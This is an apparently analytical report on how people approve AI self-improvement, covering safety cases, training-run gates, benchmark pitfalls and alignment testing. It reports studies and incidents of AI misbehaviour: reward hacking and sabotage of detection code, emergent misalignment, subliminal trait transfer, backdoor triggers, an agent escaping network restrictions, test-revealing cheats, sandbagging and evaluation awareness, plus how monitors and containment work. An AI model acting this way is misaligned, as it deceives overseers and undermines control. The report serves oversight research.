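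Participant 24, a forecasting researcher at a nonprofit, argued that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check, but a system could reach it without being dangerous, or be dangerous without reaching it. The interviews also included the remark that any AI involves some intelligence and "a compiler optimization", which is an automatic improvement to how a computer runs code. If self-improvement is defined broadly enough to include such optimizations, programmers have used self-improving software for decades.

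Participant 10 worried that a red line set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late wouldn't help when people needed it. Participant 8 was more positive, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed thresholds.

The interviews are better evidence of what the problems are than of how many researchers hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, and only one author developed the categories for the answers. The interviews also predate the acceleration that METR later estimated at Anthropic. Participant 24's argument doesn't depend on the sample, though, and it applies to every threshold above. The argument is weaker against a rule that only decides when a person should look, because a false alarm takes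 an afternoon of someone's time, whereas under a ban it could stop a useful project.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the debate focuses on the wrong thing. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he defines *weak recursion* as a technology being a key input in making more and better versions of itself. For example, metalsmiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In *strong recursion*, the technology would plan its own successor and carry out the work autonomously. Ball says that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

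He reads METR's study of Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion. Its main finding concerns well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people very often specified them. He fears that policies aimed at strong recursion will treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect, including the monitoring, security and alignment work that developers rely on to make models safer. AlphaEvolve's kernel is a good example of what he wants to protect. If tests confirmed that each such kernel gave the same results as the one it replaced, requiring senior approval as well would use up attention and reduce the risk very little.

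Ball has a professional interest in the answer, since his employer would be subject to these rules. But he writes that people should keep control "not just in name but in actual fact", and he supports laws to enforce this.

Ball's distinction is harder to apply to a single proposal. The Darwin Gödel Machine planned and carried out changes to its own code, which sounds like strong recursion if the next scaffold counts as a successor. Ball would presumably answer that people chose the model, the benchmark and the search procedure. That answer is fair, but it depends on who made the decisions around the change, which an approver can't see from the patch.

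The move from weak to strong recursion could also happen in small steps. If people handed over 5% of their remaining research decisions each month, their share would fall to about 54% of its starting level after a year and 29% after two. No single handover would look like giving an AI system control of its successor. A developer therefore needs to track the share of research decisions people still make, as well as review particular changes.

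A bipartisan bill in the US House, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators ask for some of this information. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, explains that the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to track how AI systems autonomously develop later models. Its evaluators could request a developer's own estimates of the work completed without human review and the methods used to make them. The bill would not require approval for any change, but a rising estimate of unreviewed work would be a sign that a company's list of changes needing approval had become too short.

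## Should people approve the training plan or the trained model?

Once a developer knows which changes need approval, someone still has to choose when approval happens. The approver of the new coding grader could decide before the training run, based only on a written training plan that covers the data, code, objectives, compute and procedure. Or they could decide after training, once they have tested the successor model.

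Approvers can refuse a training plan before the company has paid for the run and before there is a new model that could do harm. At that stage they can check where the data came from, try the grader on sample answers and ask how the developer will contain the model during training, but they can't yet observe how the model behaves. They can observe a trained model's behavior, at least in the situations they think to test, but by then the company has spent the money, and the model may have been running code and using tools for weeks.

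### How much does a plan reveal?

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o solely on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. They call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated situations emergent misalignment.

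The control experiment is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to judge a plan by reading it. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the user's requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a security class. The misalignment almost disappeared. An approver would have had to know that a sentence in the user's request mattered more than the code. Owain Evans, who led the project, reported that the team had asked other researchers to rate a list of possible results before publication, and that those researchers found the real results highly surprising.

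Others have since reproduced the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 40% misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and shows the effect in a model with only half a billion weights. But the size of the effect varies widely. Betley and colleagues found only about 6% on a broader set of questions fixed in advance. Dickson (*The Devil in the Details*, 2025) trained nine open-weight models on the insecure code and got 0.68% misaligned answers, compared with 0.07% before training. A reader who knows about emergent misalignment can therefore flag a suspicious dataset, but can't say whether it will do serious damage or almost none.

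People can inspect insecure code and see that it is insecure, but inspection doesn't always reveal what training data will teach a model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model (the teacher) to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model (the student) on 10,000 of the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher was a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, the student gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, even though the researchers had also filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

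They give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount in the direction δ. The student now takes one small training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on some inputs *x*. Let *J*ₓ be the matrix that describes how the network's output on *x* changes with each weight. With a squared-error loss, the student's step is proportional to E[*J*ₓᵀ*J*ₓ]δ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

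δᵀ E[*J*ₓᵀ*J*ₓ] δ = E‖*J*ₓδ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from what the teacher learned, whatever the inputs are about. The proof covers only a single small step, and real training takes many.

Transmission mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) also found that even paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect. If an AI system proposes post-training data that a model wrote, the approver should ask which model wrote it and whether the successor will start from the same base, since reading the data more closely won't help.

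Both experiments used training data that nobody would use for a real product. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to ordinary practice. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to those cheats. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training its scores worsened on every misalignment test, including tests of behaviour that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

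One fix was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misalignment beyond cheating fell by 75–90%. A reviewer might easily have cut that instruction from the plan as reckless.

The researchers made cheating likely by teaching the model how to cheat and choosing environments that were easy to exploit, so the 12% figure is weak evidence about a typical run. It is more useful for an approver to know that the model learned to cheat partway through training while the plan stayed the same. Only someone testing the model during the run could have seen the change.

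### Waiting until the end

An approver who looks only at the finished model assumes that nothing irreversible happens during training. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

OpenAI had already written an argument for why the run was safe. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to a company statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Monitoring did detect a successful attempt. But Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

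OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* puts the pause at 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI abandoned the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised what it did. Someone reviewing the training plan would have seen, on paper, a sound reward signal and a network restriction, and could reasonably have approved both.

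OpenAI's rules already accounted in principle for danger during training. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. But a developer may have to train a model to find out that it is Critical, and so may not know beforehand that it needs those safeguards.

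In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run after early signs that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company used smaller runs in the meantime to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. The people deciding about the large run therefore had results from the smaller runs to consider as well as the plan.

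### What a safety case is

The argument that failed in September was a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and military aviation, carmakers and healthcare later adopted them. The writer starts with a main claim, lists the events that could make it false, and argues that the developer has controlled each one, supporting every step with test results or records.

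For the new grader, the main claim might be that training with it won't make the successor more likely to cheat. One supporting claim would be that the grader doesn't reward known cheats, with a test on a few hundred cheating answers as evidence. Another would be that staff would notice if the model found a new cheat, supported by a trial with planted cheats. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then look for the weak step, which is hard to do when given only general assurances.

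*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases for decisions to develop a model, including training and fine-tuning, as well as decisions to deploy one. In practice, AI developers have mostly thought about deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) criticised the field for borrowing the name and leaving out much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Aircraft, for example, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, rather than because test flights don't crash. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI researchers tend to test a finished model, find nothing alarming and present this as a reason to release it.

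They also object to writing one safety case for pretraining and another for later stages, because decisions at different stages interact. They warn of "paper safety", where a document exists to confirm a decision already made.

The criticism seems right about what is missing, but the aircraft comparison also shows why it is hard to supply. Engineers know a good deal about how a wing's shape affects whether it breaks. Nobody had a comparable theory that would have predicted the different effects of Betley and colleagues' two sets of insecure code. A developer can document every training decision and still be unable to show from those decisions that the model is safe. At least for now, approval has to rely more on testing than it does in aviation, which is a reason to test earlier and more often.

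### OpenAI's conditions for continuing a run

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

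The documentation has to cover three things:

- Alignment training. People and AI agents review the training tasks and repair those that reward cheating. The developer tracks how often the model recognises a test, and sets levels at which the run may not go on. Automated graders don't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model that learns to please them there might hide what it is doing.
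- Containment. Staff attack the sandboxes (the closed environments in which the model acts) and the systems around them, using checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from partway through a run. They keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter later.
- Monitoring. Live monitors have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour at a high rate. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

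The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes these safeguards and reports that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company.

The review procedure requires more than a signature on the case. As 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior reviewers, each of whom can veto the run. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Approval also depends on the case's assumptions continuing to hold. If anyone later finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

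IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also mentions a requirement that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading answers. Subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its traits even when the data seems unrelated to them, is a good reason for this requirement.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi judged that full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of listing known risks and answering them one by one. He would count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when the safeguards stop it, and would give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff.

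His worry about lists fits what happened in September, when OpenAI had considered internet access but assumed it was impossible. The writer of a dissent report might have caught this mistake if they had tried to break the restriction instead of reading about it.

By November, OpenAI had built approval checks into its computing systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which checks every request for model output in the company's research against a list of authorised jobs. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. When a person or monitor orders a job to stop, its model output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests fail. However, Control Room can check only whether a safety case has been approved, not whether its argument is sound.

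### Approving a change before it exists

Medical regulators have dealt with a milder version of this problem for several years. Software that reads scans can improve with new data, but a full review of every update would be slow. A law passed in 2022 allows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make changes that the plan covers without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

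In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer for a plan with three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol covering the data, the retraining method, the tests and the scores the new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect each other. If an update misses a required score, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan, and a change outside the description generally needs a new application.

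So the FDA approves a plan together with the test that the finished model must pass, and the manufacturer can't lower the passing standard after seeing the results. An AI company could treat the new grader the same way. The approver would agree to its use in one named training run, on condition that the company goes back to the old grader if the model cheats more often than its predecessor on a fixed set of tasks.

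The comparison fails for larger changes. The FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, in a device with a fixed medical purpose. A general model has no fixed purpose, and emergent misalignment means that a coding change may cause damage unrelated to coding. A protocol that tested the insecure-code model only on code would have missed its answers about ruling the world. Advance approval suits a faster kernel or a new batch of practice problems much better than it suits a successor model, and even the tests for new practice problems should include some that look irrelevant.

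### Several gates

People should approve the work more than once, and each approval should permit only the next step. Approving the training plan would permit an experiment under stated conditions, but nobody could later cite it as approval of the resulting model.

| Gate | What the approver can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Training plan | Who or what wrote the data, what the grader rewards, how to contain and stop the run | How the model will behave |
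| Small trial runs | Whether the change works at all, and whether obvious side effects appear | Whether the same happens at full size |
| Checkpoints during the run | Whether the model has begun to cheat or test its restrictions, and whether the safeguards still work | Behaviour that appears later, or outside the tests |
| Finished model, before staff use it | What this particular model does in a wide range of tests | Rare or hidden behaviour, and use that nobody foresaw |

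The final approval has to come before internal use. Otherwise, staff may have the model working on its own successor while the approver is still reading test results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model being aligned.

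Testing the finished model isn't conclusive either. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave misaligned answers when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, it gave them less than 0.1% of the time, so it would have passed ordinary tests. The section "What can an approver learn about the new model's alignment?" covers the limits of such tests.

Records from earlier gates can help reviewers assess a trained model. Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that OpenAI admitted in November, will assess whether training gave a model any incentive to subvert its developers and whether tests bring out such behaviour. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will get selected checkpoints, training data and records of interventions during training. A search of the final weights might well miss a hidden trigger, but a few thousand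 examples containing it would be much easier to find in the training data.

Several approval gates help most when they miss different flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that a flawed proposal has a 70% chance of passing the plan review, a 50% chance of passing the checkpoints and a 30% chance of passing the final tests, while a sound one has a 95% chance at each. If the chances are independent, 10.5% of flawed proposals and about 86% of sound ones pass all three. If 5% of all proposals have a serious flaw, about 0.6% of approved proposals do. But if every flaw that escapes the final tests also escapes the two earlier gates, 30% of flawed proposals pass, and they make up about 1.8% of those approved. Running the same benchmark at every checkpoint is closer to the second case.

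Someone must also decide when to hold the checkpoints. A fixed schedule is simple but could miss a sudden change like the one in Anthropic's study. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose that companies show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log *p* that pretraining lowers, so a developer can track it throughout pretraining. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning produces many of those gains, so perplexity would be a poor trigger for checkpoints in the kind of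 run that OpenAI paused in September.

If a checkpoint fails, the team will probably go back to an earlier copy, change something and try again. This is reasonable, but each new attempt is another chance for a flawed model to pass by luck. If a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven independent flawed attempts passes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The approver of the finished model therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed and what the team changed each time. The training plan could set a limit on retries, after which the team would have to explain the failures before training again.

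## How can an approver tell that the new model is more capable?

At every gate, someone will tell the approver that the change works. For the new coding grader, they might say that a model trained with it solves 76% of the problems on a benchmark, up from 70%. The approver can't judge this six-point gain without knowing how the team got both numbers.

### What goes into a claimed gain

The claim has five parts, and each can mislead:

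- The score is the share of problems for which the grading software accepted the model's answer. It is too high if the model passed without solving the problem, and too low if the software rejects correct answers.
- The baseline is whatever the team compares the new model with. An old model tested with less time or worse tools makes any successor look good.
- The test set is the collection of problems. A model that saw them in training may be remembering the answers.
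- The harness is the software that presents the problems and determines what tools and memory the model has during the test.
- The number of attempts includes retries on each problem and any variants that the team tested but left out of the report. In one set-up in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 86.8% of tasks with one attempt and 90.0% if any of five attempts could count.

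Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found two of these faults in their own work. Their program, Orcetra, automatically searches for a good statistical model of a dataset. It got the best score on 57% of 513 datasets, ahead of two established rivals. But it had chosen its best candidate using the test scores, and had run for a median of 120 seconds under a nominal 60-second limit, while one rival took 62. A reader could not have spotted either fault from the original results table. After Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran 143 of the datasets, Orcetra's win rate on those fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it no longer had a statistically significant lead over either rival. Most of the fall came from equalising the computing time.

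### Two hundred worthless variants

Suppose the old model can solve 70% of all problems of a certain kind, and the test contains 500 of them chosen at random. The standard error, which measures how much the score varies by luck, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points.

Now suppose an AI system tries 200 changes to the training, none of which has any effect, and reports the variant with the highest score. A normally distributed score has a 1 in 200 chance of landing more than 2.58 standard errors above its true value, so among 200 variants about one should do so. On average, the best of 200 independent scores is about 2.75 standard errors too high:

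2.75 × 2.05 ≈ 5.6 points.

The AI system would therefore report about 75.6%, nearly the 76% in the example, without having improved anything. It would only have to leave out the other 199 results, not cheat or misstate any result.

This calculation assumes that the variants' scores are independent, as they would be if each variant had its own random set of 500 problems. In practice all the variants take the same test, so an easy set of problems raises every score and doesn't add to the gain from choosing the best one. If every pair of variants' scores has correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 2.8 points. Zhang and Zhao measured an average bias of 0.27 points, below the 1.30 given by a standard formula for the upper bound, mainly because their candidates shared a test set. The 5.6 points are therefore close to a worst case for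 luck alone.

The team removes the illusion by testing the winning variant on 500 problems that weren't used to choose it. Its earlier luck doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 70% again, give or take 2 points.

The fresh test works properly only once, because an AI system that sees the result and tries again is using the test to guide its search. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes how research agents increasingly overfit the data that guides their search as the search gets longer. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that automated research systems with access to test scores used them to decide which results to report. Someone other than the proposing system should therefore hold the fresh problems, and the proposal should state how many variants the system tried.

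Noise can also hide a real gain. If the old and new models take separate 500-problem tests, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends giving both models the same questions and comparing their results on each one. If the results differ on only 10% of the problems, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, and an approver would be unlikely to miss a true six-point gain.

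### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

More problems and better statistics don't help much if the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

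| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

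Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the approver wants to know how much useful work the model will do, since code that only fools the tests is useless. But the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, so the 11.3 hours could understate its ability. The highest figure partly reflects skill at breaking test software, which is worth knowing about for other reasons. An approver who saw only one of the three figures couldn't tell how much it depended on how cheating was counted.

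### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

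The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. It scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even at the "none" setting.

Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made the same comparison but then acknowledged that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the gain was 55 points. This is still a very large improvement, but about 40% of the 92-point gain came from changing the harness.

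ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests a model with the memory features its developer designed for it. An approver needs to see scores for the old and new models on the same harness, preferably the one staff will use. If the proposal also changes the harness, testing the old model with the new harness would show how much of the gain came from the harness.

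### Broken problems and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from SWE-bench that engineers had checked for fairness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had serious flaws. For example, some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description did not include. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so even an excellent programmer might struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%.

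Every frontier model in the audit could also reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Broken tests lower the scores of old and new models alike, so they may not distort a comparison much. Remembered answers are a bigger problem for an approver, because the new model may have seen more of them than the old one did.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. Pass rates on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks and a group of software engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

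If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete fix would pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. An approver could learn a lot by having an engineer read twenty of the problems that only the new model solved.

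### From a small trial to the full model

Even a real gain on a sound test may disappear in a larger model. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days.

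Their best method also scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which they had not used in the search. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic cautions that it tested only one idea at that scale, with a simple scoring method. It also observed that the Claude copies tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they were given.

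Anthropic later reported better results from a study in which AI-designed fixes for alignment failures such as deception still worked on tests withheld from the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging, but the step from a trial model to a frontier model can be much bigger. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 also worked directly on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. This approach costs more but requires less extrapolation.

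Small trials can also lead developers to choose the wrong training data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that minor changes to the training settings can reverse which of two datasets looks better. Researchers usually give every small model the same settings to make the comparison fair, but each dataset has its own best settings. A method that accounted for this made small trials much more reliable across 23 data mixtures. Even so, small trials alone can't establish that a result holds at a larger scale, as *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out, so someone has to do some larger runs.

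The approver should therefore ask for trials at several sizes. Suppose a change raised the score by 6 points in a model with 1 billion weights, 4 points with 4 billion and 2 points with 16 billion. If the trend continued, the gain would be zero at 64 billion. The smallest model's result would look the best, even though it would be the least relevant to the decision.

### How capable could it be?

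To justify the change, an approver needs evidence that the new model is at least somewhat better. To decide whether the safeguards are adequate, they also need an upper estimate of its dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. A score that errs low is suitable for the first purpose, but for the second it could lead them to accept inadequate safeguards.

METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. An approver could ask whether the safeguards would be enough for a model at the top of that range. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of one range was 11,400 hours, more than a year of round-the-clock work, which is too high to be a useful limit.

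Weak testing can make a model look much less capable than it is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and discarded the oldest parts of the game history. Changing those two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues list sensitivity to the set-up among the main limitations of tests of AI research ability. They also warn that models quickly reach the top of many tests. A score of 99.9% can't show how much harder a problem the model could solve.

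A model might also do badly on purpose, which is often called sandbagging. It could do this if it recognised that it was being tested (see "What can an approver learn about the new model's alignment?") and expected a high score to lead to restrictions. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, but did not report that the model held back. For now, sandbagging is best treated as a possibility that a low score can't rule out.

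Testers can check whether a low score understates the model's ability by retesting it with better tools, more time and a little training on similar tasks. They can also check whether it has done the same kind of work during training or for staff. For dangerous abilities, testers should often report the best of many attempts, since an attacker who can retry needs only one success. These checks can't rule out greater ability, so the approver should leave a margin between the highest measured ability and the level the safeguards can handle.

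### Who decides what "better" means?

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, raises a more basic difficulty in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*. He asks how people would know what counts as "better", and suggests they might ask each new AI system to refine the definition. After a few generations, the systems could be quite different from the ones people started with.

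AI systems already help decide what counts as a good test. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the review with AI agents found that 4.1% of tasks had tests that checked too little and so accepted incomplete work, while the engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4%. Even if they didn't favour their successors, relying on the agents alone would have left more of these tests in the benchmark, and developers might have kept rewarding models for passing them.

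Requiring approval for any change to the tests (see "Which changes to an AI system need approval?") would limit this problem. The company should also run both models on both versions of a revised test. Suppose the old model scored 70% on the old version and the new model scores 80% on a version that an AI system has revised. If the old model scores 79% on the revised version, nearly all of the gain came from the revision. AI graders create a similar problem (see "Does AI assistance make human evaluators more accurate?").

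People will have to replace tests as the answers leak and models reach the maximum score, so someone will have to keep deciding what the new tests should reward. Suppose a successor writes working code twice as fast, but its code is harder for people to read. A benchmark can measure both changes, but a person still has to decide whether the extra speed justifies the loss of readability.

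## What can an approver learn about the new model's alignment?

A successor trained with the new coding grader may write better code and also be more willing to cheat. A colleague who tells the approver that the model is aligned could be making any of three claims:

- The model behaved well in tests. Anyone with the test records can check this, as long as the graders scored them correctly.
- The model will behave well in use. This is a prediction. It depends on how closely the tests resemble the work people will give the model, and on whether the model acts the same way when it doesn't think it is being tested.
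- The model has no hidden aim, meaning a goal that it pursues when it can and conceals from its developers. Good behaviour is weak evidence for this, because a model with a hidden aim might behave well until it had a reason not to. Searches of the training data and the model's internal states can provide better evidence.

A model can fail in use without any hidden aim, for example because a careless grader taught it to write code that works only on the tests. It can also have a hidden aim and never get a chance to act on it.

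### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose testers give the successor 3,000 chances to cheat and it never does. If the trials are independent and the model cheats with probability *p* in each, the chance of seeing no cheating is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / 3000 ≈ 3 / 3000 = 0.1%.

If people then give the model a million similar tasks, the clean result is still compatible with up to about 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound on the failure rate to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A thousand failures might be tolerable if the model only special-cased tests, but even one successful attempt to disable the company's monitoring might be unacceptable.

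The bound is too low if the trials aren't independent. Testers could reach 3,000 trials by running 30 prompts 100 times each. If the model either always or never cheats on a given prompt, they have only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

It also covers only the kinds of task in the test. Suppose 1% of real tasks are unlike anything the testers tried. The model could fail on all of them, so the overall bound becomes

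0.99 × 0.1% + 1% ≈ 1.1%,

or about 11,000 failures in a million. Running more of the same tests would reduce only the 0.1%.

Developers can narrow this gap by replaying real conversations and having the new model write the last reply. But the earlier messages still come from another model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that which model wrote them still affected how test-like a conversation looked, even after regenerating up to nine messages.

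### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the problem worse because the model may behave well in exactly the situations the testers see. Li and colleagues assembled 746 records of conversations and agent work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They measured the probability that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

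These scores come from asking the models directly, so they probably overstate how often a model would notice a test unprompted. They could also be too low if a model hid its ability.

Models sometimes say that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% across training. If a model cheats less at later checkpoints but also recognises more of the tests, the approver can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

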